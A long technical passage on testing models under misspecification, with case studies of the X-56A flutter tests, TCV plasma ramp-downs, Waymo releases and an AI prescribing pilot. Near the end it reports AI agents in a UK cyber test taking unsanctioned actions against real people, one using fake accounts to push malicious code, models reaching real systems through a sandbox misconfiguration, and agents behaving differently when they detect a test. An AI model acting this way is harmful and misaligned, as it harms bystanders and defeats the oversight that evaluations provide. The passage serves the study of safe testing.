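$$\mathbb E(\hat f-f^*)^2=\mathbb E(\bar f-f^*)^2+\mathbb E(\hat f-\bar f)^2+2\,\mathbb E\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big].$$

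No amount of data reduces the first term. The second comes from imperfect fitting. The third is positive when the two errors tend to point the same way and negative when they partly cancel. The R-IDeA criterion therefore favours measurements that are informative, resemble the conditions of use and are likely to make the errors cancel. It had the lowest error in three simulated problems with a wrong model: fitting a line to a curve, locating signal sources and modelling drug concentrations.

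A later paper, *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025), found that R-IDeA did much worse than the other methods on a drug problem with outliers or the wrong noise distribution. Two of the paper's three authors had also worked on R-IDeA. Their new method gives less weight to suspicious readings, both when fitting the model and when choosing the next experiment. It generally outperformed ordinary Bayesian design when the data contained outliers, but learned more slowly on the drug problem when the model was correct.

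Giving less weight to surprising readings makes sense if a sensor sometimes fails. It could be dangerous if the equation is wrong, because the two readings at 12 m/s that show the curve would also look like outliers. Engineers should look for a physical cause before they let software discount surprising readings.

*Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration* (Yang, Dong and Wu, 2026) compares the usual information gain with the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far an experiment moves probability across parameter values. In a test of locating a source, information gain led to faster learning when the model was right, while the Wasserstein distance was more robust when the model was wrong. But the Wasserstein distance can also give a less informative result a higher score. If all values between $-1$ and 1 are equally likely at first, learning that the parameter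 is exactly 0 scores 0.58, while learning only that it is either 0.25 or 0.75 scores 0.63.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* uses worst-case reasoning to derive a modified information gain and partly random designs. None of these criteria is clearly best for every kind of fault, so a team shouldn't rely on any of them to make up for a missing test.

#### Discrepancy terms

Huan and colleagues describe adding to the model as a natural response to misspecification. A *discrepancy term* represents the difference between the model and reality, and engineers estimate it along with the other parameters. *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) uses a neural network for this term. At each stage, the method chooses an experiment to learn the model's own parameters, then updates the network with the new data.

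In the wind example, the simplest discrepancy term is $\beta x^2$. It removes the error of 1.6 but makes extrapolation much less precise. The smallest possible variance at $x=3$ from measurements between $-1$ and 1 rises from $9/n$ to $289/n$. For a standard deviation of 0.1, the team needs 28,900 measurements instead of 900. Measuring at 12 m/s itself would take only 100. The larger number is more realistic if the response may curve, and it strengthens the case for extending the safe range. A neural network can vary in many more ways than a quadratic, so data from low winds constrain its value at 12 m/s even less.

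#### Reweighting

A team can also reweight its readings, as in importance sampling, so that conditions it measured too often count for less. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives weights that remove the bias from estimates of a model's average error. In the paper's tests, using the weights during training improved a linear regression but slightly harmed most of the neural networks. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a network tends to fit its training data too closely, and that the bias from choosing unusual examples partly cancels this. They expect the weights to be useful in most cases for evaluating a finished model.

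The correction works fully only if every relevant condition has some chance of being selected. Readings at $-1$ and 1 can't represent 12 m/s, however they are weighted. When coverage is thin, the fitting method also matters. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that ordinary least squares can multiply the error from misspecification by the coverage ratio, and gives an algorithm that avoids this. Even after reweighting, the data cover some conditions in more detail than others, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes, so they can't fully replace a random sample.

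#### Setting aside part of the budget

The simplest protection against a wrong model class is to take some measurements that were not chosen using the model. Sloman and colleagues recommend exploratory trials, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random with a small probability. In the wind example, a team with 900 measurements could take 20% of them at $x=0$ and split the rest between the ends. The curvature would then be 2.4 standard errors from zero. If the true relationship were a straight line, the variance at 12 m/s would be only 22% higher than with an equal split between the two ends.

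Sloman and colleagues also suggest assuming more noise than the model seems to need. In their simulations this removed the active-learning bias, almost entirely because the predictions became less confident. Assuming extra noise is useful if the team has no time for anything else, but it would also make the curve harder to detect.

### Testing the whole model class

Ma and colleagues combine exploration with a formal test of the model class. Their algorithm proposes a change to the equations, such as an extra interaction or a delay, together with an experiment that would show whether the change is needed. Before each result $Y_s$ arrives, it fixes an alternative prediction $q_s$. After $n$ results, the evidence against the current class is

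$$E_n=\frac{\prod_{s=1}^{n}q_s(Y_s)}{\sup_\theta\prod_{s=1}^{n}p_\theta(Y_s)}.$$

The denominator uses the parameter values that best fit the data already collected. This favors the current class, but the same values must fit all the experiments. The algorithm rejects the class when $E_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If the class is correct, the chance that this ever happens is at most $\alpha$, however long the team continues and whenever it looks at the results. A team that applied an ordinary 5% test to all its data after each of ten equal batches would reject a correct model about 19% of the time.

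Each revised class needs its own test. To keep the total chance of a false rejection below 5%, Ma and colleagues allow $0.05/[j(j+1)]$ for class number $j$. The thresholds for the first three classes are therefore 40, 120 and 240. A revised class can be fitted to all the old data, but the evidence for or against it must come from new data.

They tried this on 400 simulated systems with a budget of 32 experiments each, and counted how often each method found the exact missing mechanism:

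| How the method chose experiments and revisions | Mechanism found | Experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| Spread experiments evenly | 47% | 30.9 |
| Experiment where candidate models disagree | 58% | 28.7 |
| Revise when residuals are large | 62% | 25.1 |
| Class test, with change and experiment chosen separately | 79.5% | 21.6 |
| Class test, with change and experiment chosen together | 89.5% | 18.7 |

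Even spacing did worst, so exploratory points work better alongside targeted experiments than in place of them. The full method gave 10% weight to covering the range of experiments. When it refitted the parameters separately for each experiment, its success rate fell to 70.5%, because each fit could hide part of the problem.

The algorithm could express all 400 missing mechanisms. In another 200 systems, it could not express the missing mechanism. It correctly reported that its list of changes was insufficient in 88% of these cases and wrongly supported a model in 5.5%. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the decisive experiment was 2.6 times beyond the edge of the initial data. A drone team would first have to show that such a step was safe, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that expensive or irreversible experiments need further work.

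### Accepting the model

A model that has survived a test for faults may simply have faced too little data. To accept it, the team needs positive evidence that it predicts the candidate policy's flights well enough. One way to get this is as follows:

1. Freeze the model, the policy and the software. Write down the test conditions, the number of flights, what counts as a miss and how many misses the team will allow.
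2. Before each flight, simulate the candidate policy many times with plausible parameters and gusts. Draw a band that contains 99% of the simulated flights from start to finish.
3. Fly the candidate policy in the conditions it will meet, or the closest safe ones. Don't use these flights to fit the model.
4. Count the flights that leave the band at any time, and accept or reject the model by the rule from step 1.
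5. After a rejection, use the flights to find the cause and refit the model. Then collect new flights for the next test.

The band has to cover whole flights, because small errors at each step can accumulate. Separate bands for each step would be misleading because, if each contains 95% of outcomes and the errors are independent, only 0.6% of 100-step flights stay inside every band. To get a band for the whole flight, engineers can record each simulated flight's largest deviation from the average path, relative to the typical deviation at that moment. They then find the value that 99% of flights stay below.

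Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that at least 90% of real flights stay inside the band. It can make 61 flights and accept the model if no more than two leave the band, provided the flights are independent. If the band really contains 99% of flights, the model passes 98% of the time. If it contains only 95%, the model passes 41% of the time, even though it meets the requirement. The team should therefore aim for a band that contains well over 90% of flights.

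A very wide band passes the test easily, so the safety calculation has to use the same band. If the band includes the wall, the drone isn't safe, even if the model is well calibrated. The test also can't rule out rare errors. By the $3/n$ rule, limiting the miss rate to 1 in 1,000 flights would require about 3,000 flights without a miss, so for rare dangers the team still depends on safety margins and targeted tests.

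#### Repeated tests and early stopping

Test flights are no longer a useful check on the model once the team has used them to improve it. If the team tests 20 unsuitable versions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Using fresh flights for each version doesn't fully solve this, because each new version could also pass by luck. The team can divide the 5% among versions in the same way as Ma and colleagues do for rejections. If each version is allowed two misses, the first then needs 70 flights and the second 83.

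Those flights also use up the risk budget, so it is better to look for faults first in old logs and a few flights at the edge of the safe range, and to save the acceptance test for a model the team expects to pass. If the budget runs out before the test is complete, the model doesn't count as accepted.

The team can stop early if the model is clearly failing. A simple version of the sequential test compares the claim that 99% of flights stay inside the band with the alternative that only 90% do. Each miss multiplies the evidence against the model by $0.10/0.01=10$, and each success multiplies it by $0.90/0.99=0.91$. At a threshold of 20, a second miss within the first 18 flights rejects the model. If the 99% claim is true, the chance of ever reaching the threshold is at most 5%. The campaign's rules for stopping after a crash or an unexpected margin still apply, however many misses there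 have been.

### Finding the cause of a failed test

The pattern of errors often suggests what is wrong:

| Problem | How it shows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The bands are wide, but real flights stay inside them | Measure more in the states the candidate policy visits |
| Wrong equation | Average errors change steadily with speed or angle, and more data don't remove them | Add a term, then test the new class on fresh flights |
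| Missing variable | The same recorded state leads to different results on different days | Measure the missing variable, such as wind direction or battery voltage |
| Wrong noise model | Errors average zero, but flights leave the band too often | Study the extreme readings and allow for larger or longer gusts |
| Errors that accumulate | One-step predictions are good, but whole flights drift away | Fit the model to longer stretches of flight and look for slow effects |
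| Overused test data | The model does well on old test flights and badly on new ones | Stop using the old flights as a test |
| A change in the drone | Errors start after a repair or grow with wear | Repeat an earlier flight, then repair the drone or refit the model |
| Unexpected states | The candidate policy goes where the team has few data | Forecast its path again and plan new experiments there |

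Several problems can occur together, and some look alike. For example, a worn propeller and a wrong drag equation can both make the drone drift in strong wind. Repeating an early calm-air flight is an easy way to tell them apart, because the worn propeller should affect that flight too. If no revised model passes the checks, the team again has to restrict where the drone flies.

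## How aircraft, fusion and vehicle programmes do it

Test teams for aircraft, fusion machines and driverless cars all have to take a real machine close to states that could wreck it or hurt people. They go in steps, and before each step they need a reason to expect it to be safe. The strength of that reason depends on what they can measure along the way.

### Flying an aircraft into flutter

An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which it can fly safely. One limit is *flutter*, a self-reinforcing vibration. When a wing bends, the air forces on it change. Above a certain speed, those forces push in time with the bending and make it grow, sometimes until the wing breaks. Designers usually prevent this by making wings stiffer, which adds weight.

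The X-56A is a remotely piloted flying wing, 8.5 m across, with wings so flexible that flutter begins well within its speed range. Its purpose was to test whether a controller could suppress the flutter. Schaefer, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft*, describe how NASA took it from 60 to 120 knots in 31 flights. The team raised the speed by 10 knots at a time until it was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed, and by 5 knots after that. At each new speed it went through the same sequence:

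1. Flick the outer control surfaces by 1° to 1.5° for a quarter of a second, and measure how quickly the resulting vibration dies out.
2. Have the pilot climb, descend and bank, to check that the aircraft responds predictably.
3. Add test signals to the controller and calculate how much stronger or slower its corrections could become before it lost control.
4. Move all the control surfaces in a designed pattern and fit a new model to the response.

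For the first check, engineers in the control room estimated the *damping ratio* $\zeta$ within moments of the flick. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the heights of two successive peaks in a lightly damped vibration,

$$\zeta\approx\frac{1}{2\pi}\ln\frac{A_1}{A_2}.$$

Testing could continue only if the damping ratio $\zeta$ was above 0.04, meaning each swing was at least 22% smaller than the one before. At zero the vibration never dies out, and below zero it grows.

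The third check also had fixed limits. The controller had to remain stable if its corrections became about 40% stronger or arrived a twelfth of a cycle late. The engineers extrapolated these stability margins to the next speed, and retuned the controller if either the measured or the extrapolated values were too low. This is the same reasoning as in the rule for enlarging a safe set, except that the engineers used their judgement instead of a known limit on how fast the margin can change.

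#### Inputs for fitting the model

The X-56A has five pairs of control surfaces, and testing them one after another would have meant more time at risky speeds. The team moved all five at once with *multisines*, which are sums of sine waves. Over a test of $T$ seconds, pair $j$ receives

$$u_j(t)=\sum_{k\in K_j}A_k\sin\left(\frac{2\pi kt}{T}+\varphi_k\right),$$

where the sets $K_j$ have no whole numbers in common. No two pairs share a frequency, so the signals are uncorrelated over the full test and engineers can separate their effects. They choose the phases $\varphi_k$ to keep the peaks from coinciding. Ten waves of 1° each would add up to 10° if all their peaks coincided, but well-chosen phases can keep the total below 4°.

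The controller stays on during these tests because the aircraft needs it near flutter. The added signals keep the command from depending only on the state, the fixed relationship that made the drone's $a$ and $b$ impossible to tell apart.

NASA's design model of the aircraft had 325 state variables, but the model that engineers fitted in flight had only six, two for each of three motions: the pitching of the whole aircraft, the bending of the wings and the twisting of the wings. Six were enough because the engineers already knew from physics which motions mattered. The pitching frequency rises with airspeed until it is close to the bending frequency, and the two motions begin to exchange energy.

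#### Predicting the flutter speed

Damping alone gives a late warning. In the flight data, the damping of the dangerous vibration began to fall at about 100 knots, and flutter began at 111 to 114 knots, depending on how much fuel was left. A team that raised the speed by 10 knots at a time could have had just one warning. Schaefer and colleagues therefore also tracked the *Zimmerman stability margin* $F$, which combines the frequencies $\omega_1,\omega_2$ and decay rates $\beta_1,\beta_2$ of the two motions. It reaches zero when one of them stops dying out. If both are lightly damped and their frequencies are well apart,

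$$F\approx\frac{\beta_1\beta_2}{(\beta_1+\beta_2)^2}\left(\omega_2^2-\omega_1^2\right)^2.$$

So $F$ shrinks as the frequencies approach each other, even if the damping hasn't changed. If they move from 10 and 20 radians per second to 14 and 18, $F$ falls by about 80%.

After each step, the team fitted a quadratic curve to $F$ against airspeed and predicted flutter at the speed where the curve would reach zero. The prediction was far off with only low-speed data, but was correct to within 1 knot once the tests reached 10 knots below flutter. The same method predicted a second kind of flutter at 138 to 144 knots, but this prediction deserves less trust because it extrapolates at least 18 knots beyond the fastest flight.

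NASA saw the same pattern on an earlier test wing, which it flew in steps until flutter began at 460 knots. Tech Briefs reports that methods based only on flight data predicted the flutter speed poorly at first, then converged on the correct value. The flutterometer, which calculates a worst case from a model, gave a reasonable limit from the start, and its estimates stayed conservative throughout. Engineers had measured the wing's natural frequencies on the ground before it flew, 14.05 Hz for bending and 22.38 Hz for twisting, and Tech Briefs says they used these tests to build the models. It makes sense to plan the early steps with a worst-case model and rely more on the flight data later.

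#### Switching the controller off

Above 111 knots, the X-56A stayed stable only because of its controller. To confirm this, the team flicked the control surfaces and then froze them, so that nothing corrected the vibration. They began below the flutter speed and froze the surfaces for one cycle of vibration, then gradually increased this to three or four. About 2 knots past the onset of flutter, the motion was close to the test limits by the third cycle, and the team did not run these tests at higher speeds. After each freeze, the controller switched back on and damped the vibration.

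The flights also revealed a small, steady pitching oscillation near and above the flutter speed, which a purely linear model could not have predicted. The actuators had a little slack and did not respond to very small commands, so the aircraft was effectively uncontrolled until the oscillation grew large enough for the control surfaces to move.

The worst failure came before any of these steps. Lockheed Martin built two X-56As and lost the first on its first take-off with flexible wings. The aircraft had already made a series of successful flights, but those tested a different, stiff set of wings. Small increases in speed can't help with a first take-off, because the aircraft needs about 65 knots to leave the ground. The X-56A is also least stable in pitch at take-off, when its tank is full.

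### Shutting down a fusion plasma

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot, electrically charged gas, or plasma, with a large current running through it. In a *disruption*, the plasma suddenly becomes unstable and releases its energy and current into the machine. Higher energy and current cause more damage, so operators try to end each pulse gently by ramping the current down, though the ramp-down can itself cause a disruption.

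One reason is the *Greenwald limit* on density. The fraction of the limit in use is

$$f_{\text{GW}}=\frac{n\pi a^2}{I_p},$$

where $n$ is the plasma's density, $a$ its radius and $I_p$ the current in suitable units. If a plasma is at 80% of the limit and the current falls by 20% before any particles escape, it reaches 100%. Ramping down too slowly leaves the plasma in a dangerous state for longer.

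Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, designed ramp-downs for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Their model starts from an energy balance:

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\frac{W}{\tau}+\text{heating}-\text{radiation}.$$

Here $W$ is the stored energy and $\tau$ is how long the plasma retains it. The value of $\tau$ comes from a formula fitted to data, and a neural network can adjust it by at most 25% in either direction. Earlier models without this physical structure often needed thousands of pulses. This one was trained on 311. Only five of those were in the high-performance conditions from which the team wanted to shut the plasma down safely, and none of the five had a complete ramp-down.

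An optimiser then searched for a plan that would bring the current down to 40 kA quickly. It tested each plan on many simulated plasmas with different starting conditions and errors, and penalised any plan that made more than 5% of them cross a limit. The result was a fixed schedule for the current, heating and plasma shape, which the team programmed into the machine.

#### Nine pulses

Without optimisation, two pulses had disrupted at about 80 kA. The experiment with optimised plans then took nine pulses:

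| Pulses | What happened | What the team did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reached the target before disrupting, but with the wrong plasma shape | Traced the fault to old control software |
| 2–3 | Used for debugging | Fixed the software |
| 4 | The plasma moved vertically and disrupted | Added errors in the plasma's position to the simulations |
| 5–7 | Ended at low current and energy, starting from 140 kA | Retrained the model and raised the current |
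| 8–9 | Ended below 40 kA, starting from 170 kA | |

The fourth pulse shows that a plan can be safe as designed but unsafe when small errors occur. The plasma's vertical instability was tolerable with the plasma exactly in position, but a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the instability grow about ten times as fast. A later pulse had similar errors without the same effect, because the new plan kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, which helped to stabilise it.

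For the last two pulses, the team raised the starting current by about 20%, to a level where TCV had no ramp-down data for this kind of plasma. It recorded its predictions beforehand. One pulse mostly stayed within the predicted range. The other strayed further because a heating beam lost power and a magnetic instability was already present, neither of which the model included. That pulse still ended safely, but a safe ending doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, so only the pulse that mostly stayed within range provides much support for the model.

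Wang and colleagues report statistically significant improvements, but urge caution because there were few pulses and a tokamak's behaviour drifts from day to day. Even if all five pulses had used the same plan, five good endings in a row would only give a 95% upper confidence limit of 45% on the failure rate, the same as for five successful nuclear tests. The two pulses at the higher current, taken alone, give a limit of 78%.

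A 20% step can also have a large effect. At JET, a much larger tokamak in England, raising the current by about 15% increased the share of pulses that disrupted from roughly 20% to 50%. TCV could tolerate failures and learn from them because its currents are low. ITER, now under construction in France, is designed for 15 million amperes, almost 90 times the current in the last two pulses, and a series of trial disruptions there would be unacceptable. Wang and colleagues propose that such machines start at low power and retrain the model as they raise it. Retraining took under ten hours, so computing time shouldn't delay this.

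### Releasing driverless cars in stages

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists simulation, closed courses and public roads as the three basic kinds of testing. For most of Waymo's first 20 million miles on public roads, a trained person sat behind the wheel, ready to take over.

The company still begins this way with a new vehicle or city. According to Waymo (2025), it compares the cars' driving in each new city with a proven baseline, adjusts the software to local conditions, and validates it on the road and in simulation. In July 2026, Waymo announced driverless trips in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first only for employees (*From the road*, 2026). By September, the first members of the public could ride in three of those cities, with more to follow gradually (*Welcoming our first riders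 in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026).

#### What a release has to pass

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve new software. Some concern cybersecurity or whether engineers have completed their checks. Others measure how the car drives:

- In simulated conflicts that other road users start, engineers compare the car's collisions and their severity with those of a model of an attentive human driver.
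- To predict collision rates, they combine real collisions with near misses that they replay in simulation to see how each could have ended.
- They keep a catalogue of situations likely to cause serious injury, and track how often new kinds turn up.
- They compare how often the car breaks traffic rules or stops where it shouldn't with target rates.

The third is a way to estimate what the catalogue is missing. If 1,000 serious conflicts include 20 kinds that occurred only once, a standard estimate puts the chance that the next conflict will be of a new kind at 20 in 1,000, or 2%. This estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so it does not carry over to a new city or type of road.

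The owners of each method report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board decides whether to release the software, and where, in what weather, how fast and for how many miles it can drive. It can allow fewer miles in a rainier city if the evidence about rain is weak. A cap on mileage limits the expected harm. If the evidence only rules out serious crash rates above 1 in a million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes to at most 0.1.

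But a clean 100,000 miles is far short of the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and would by itself support a limit of only 1 in 33,000 miles. To justify raising the cap, the board also needs the simulations, near misses and minor collisions. It relies on judgement too, because the risk can't currently be fully added up in numbers, according to Favarò and colleagues. They don't publish the targets, so outsiders can't check how demanding the targets are.

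#### Closed lanes, police signals and school buses

The trouble in November 2026 happened on freeways, which were already part of the approved operating conditions. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) lists those conditions as all road types, speed limits and times of day, and all weather except widespread snow or ice. The letter also cites data showing fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, but that comparison covers surface streets, so it can't show how the cars handle a freeway with some lanes closed.

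California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways that month. The state's motor vehicle department said that three had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet, and that some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

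Two years earlier, the German testing company TÜV SÜD had independently reviewed Waymo's programme for working with emergency services. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that TÜV SÜD confirmed in closed-course tests that the car could recognise officers' hand signals. The assessors may still have been right, because the software has changed since then and recognising a signal on a test track is a different task from obeying every officer at every junction. A test of whether the car can do something provides little evidence about how often it fails. TÜV SÜD's later audits, described by Waymo (2025), covered the company's safety case and remote assistance. They checked methods and processes, which matters, but they didn't measure a crash rate either.

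Fixes also need testing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and said it had finished installing the fix on 17 November. A year later, the US road safety regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Because Waymo's service was growing, this count can't show whether the rate per encounter with a stopped bus fell, but the fix clearly didn't end the problem.

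### What makes small steps work

The three programmes differ in how easily a team can tell it is approaching danger and in what the team can do at that point.

| | X-56A | TCV | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team increases | Airspeed | Plasma current | Cities, road types, weather and mileage |
| Warning signs | Damping and frequencies | Density and vertical instability | Near misses and broken rules |
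| What it can do | Slow down | End the pulse, with some risk | Restrict or suspend the service |
| What physics explains | Which motions cause flutter | The energy balance, but not all losses | The car's motion, but not what people do |

NASA had the best conditions for testing step by step. Danger increased with airspeed, so the engineers always knew that flying slower was safer, and they could measure how close the aircraft was to flutter before it began. The aircraft carried no crew, and the programme had spare flexible wings and a parachute for the aircraft.

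At TCV, the plasma current is a less reliable guide to how dangerous a pulse is, because the plasma's shape and density also matter. Some measured quantities are only weakly related to disruptions. Using physics reduced the number of pulses the model needed, but didn't reveal the fault in the control software or the effect of small position errors. The team found both by running pulses that went wrong, which worked because they could change the plan before the next pulse.

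Driverless cars have no single setting that testers can move gradually from safe to dangerous. A car that drives perfectly in open lanes may misread the cones around a closed one without getting gradually worse as it approaches. Its earlier miles would then give no warning equivalent to falling damping. A mileage cap limits how many people the mistake can affect but doesn't make it easier to predict. If the mistake injures someone, Waymo can withdraw the software but can't undo the injury.

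In a wind tunnel, engineers can raise the wind speed, measure how quickly a delivery drone recovers from a push, and turn the fans down if recovery takes too long. Over a crowded street, the drone's safety also depends on where people walk and how they react to it, which a wind tunnel test can't measure.

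## Testing models of settings that contain people and AI agents

A prescribing app deals with patients, pharmacies and regulators. An AI agent that writes software works among other people's accounts and programs. A world model for either system has to predict what people and other software will do, which makes experiments harder in several ways.

Testers can rarely reset a setting that contains people and AI agents. Engineers can fly a drone past the same wall in the same wind fifty times, but a doctor can't return a patient to the condition they were in before a bad skin reaction. Engineers can restore a simulated computer network from a copy, but they can't do the same for systems outside the simulation that an agent has changed.

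People also react to what they learn from a test. If an app turns away applicants who mention a certain medicine, some later applicants will leave it out. Data from the first few months then describe applicants who had not yet learned to omit it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, in which drivers grow bolder around self-driving cars.

Experiments can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, asked AI agents to break into simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards,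 affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. Tighter internet access protects bystanders but makes the tests less like a real attack.

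The barrier that separates a test from outside systems also needs testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases because it left out some tests that also had internet access.

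### Allowing for every plausible behaviour

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. They propose giving each person in the world model a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then show that the system meets its specification for every behaviour in the set. Engineers can still use precise models for the machinery in the same system.

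The guarantee becomes looser when the model allows for a wider range of human behavior. Suppose a drone needs 1.5 seconds to get out of a pedestrian's way. If people never move faster than 2 m/s, it has to stay 3 m from them. If they might run at 8 m/s, it has to stay 12 m away, so it can't pass anyone on a street 10 m wide.

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose a skin cream causes a serious reaction in 0.1% of patients who follow the instructions, 0.5% of those who use too much, and 5% of those who combine it with a medicine they didn't mention.

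| What the world model assumes about patients | Limit on serious reactions |
|---|---|
| 90% follow the instructions, 9% use too much and 1% hide a medicine | 0.19% |
| At most 3% hide a medicine, and the others may use too much | 0.64% |
| Any patient may do any of these things | 5% |

The last assumption requires no data on how common each behaviour is, but its limit is 27 times as high as the first one's. The middle assumption is a useful compromise because it depends on only one share, which an experiment can measure. If pharmacy records show that 8 of 500 patients hid a medicine, the 95% upper limit on that share is about 2.9%. The limit is no longer valid if patients learn that mentioning the medicine leads to a refusal.

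The set also has to include what people actually do. As with the Lipschitz constant in safe exploration, data can show that the set is too small but not that it is large enough. A very large set, however, may leave no acceptable policy. For example, if the set includes patients who swallow the cream, the app may have to refuse everyone. Somebody therefore has to decide which behaviours to leave out.

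Checking every combination of behaviours one by one soon becomes impossible. Twenty people with three possible behaviours each have about 3.5 billion combinations. A verifier needs an argument that covers them all, such as one showing that a certain minimum distance is safe whatever each person does.

### Whether anyone can validate such a model

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone could collect enough evidence to trust a model of a setting this complicated. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a politician's speech, so its developers don't know whose behaviour to model. They would also need facts about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with a perfect model of physics, people would need facts about human cells to tell whether a molecule is toxic.

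Driverless cars are a discouraging precedent. They have attracted huge investment and their task is narrower than a chatbot's, but no company can prove that its cars will never crash. A proof also describes a particular design, and someone using an AI service over the internet can't easily check that the system answering them is the one in the proof. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a milder criticism in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and favours a mix of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do.

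Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions. They also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

This is a fair answer to anyone who promises an equally strong guarantee by another method. But it doesn't help an operator decide how far to trust a particular model, and some methods rely on assumptions that are much easier to test. If a doctor approves every prescription an AI writes, safety depends on how often doctors miss a dangerous mistake. A clinic can measure this by adding known mistakes to the queue and removing any that get through, without predicting which mistakes the AI will make. The critics seem right about open-ended systems such as chatbots, but a narrow task may require few enough assumptions to check one at a time.

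### A staged trial of AI prescriptions

Utah is trying something close to this. The state has allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives the details. The last column uses the $3/n$ rule.

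| Stage | What the physician does | 95% limit on the failure rate if there are no failures |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it | 3% |
| 500 patients | Reviews the AI's decisions daily, after the fact | 0.6% |
| Later patients | Reviews a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

The first stage is a good experiment because if the AI makes a mistake and the physician notices, the patient doesn't receive the wrong treatment. It shows what the AI would prescribe, but not how patients would have done on the prescriptions the physician rejected.

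These limits depend on what counts as a failure. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagree with 4%, the chance of no disagreements among 100 patients is 1.7%. Four disagreements would give an upper limit of about 9%. Many disagreements may be matters of taste, so the company should count dangerous prescriptions separately, using a definition written beforehand. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may agree too readily. The company could detect this by asking some physicians to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

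Reviewing a weekly sample is a poor way to find rare mistakes. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and a physician reviews 10% of them. In a year, the AI would write about ten dangerous prescriptions. The physician would see one on average, and would have a 35% chance of seeing none. A bad reaction may also appear only after the review, so the company needs to follow up with patients too.

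Most of the protection probably comes from limits on what the AI can do. It chooses from preapproved treatments, can't prescribe oral medicines and doesn't treat severe acne. These limits reduce the worst possible harm however patients behave, so relying on them requires less knowledge of patients than predicting what they will do.

The pilot also ends after a year, on October 5, 2027. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar rule for guaranteed safe AI: after a fixed period, a system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. When the time limit is reached, the state can check whether patients have changed how they use the app. The rules might change sooner. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

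### AI systems that recognise a test

AI agents can also react to being tested. If an agent detects signs of a test and changes its behavior in response, those signs are part of the state. Because deployment leads to states without the signs present during testing, the coverage ratio can be infinite even if the agent performs exactly the same tasks in testing and deployment.

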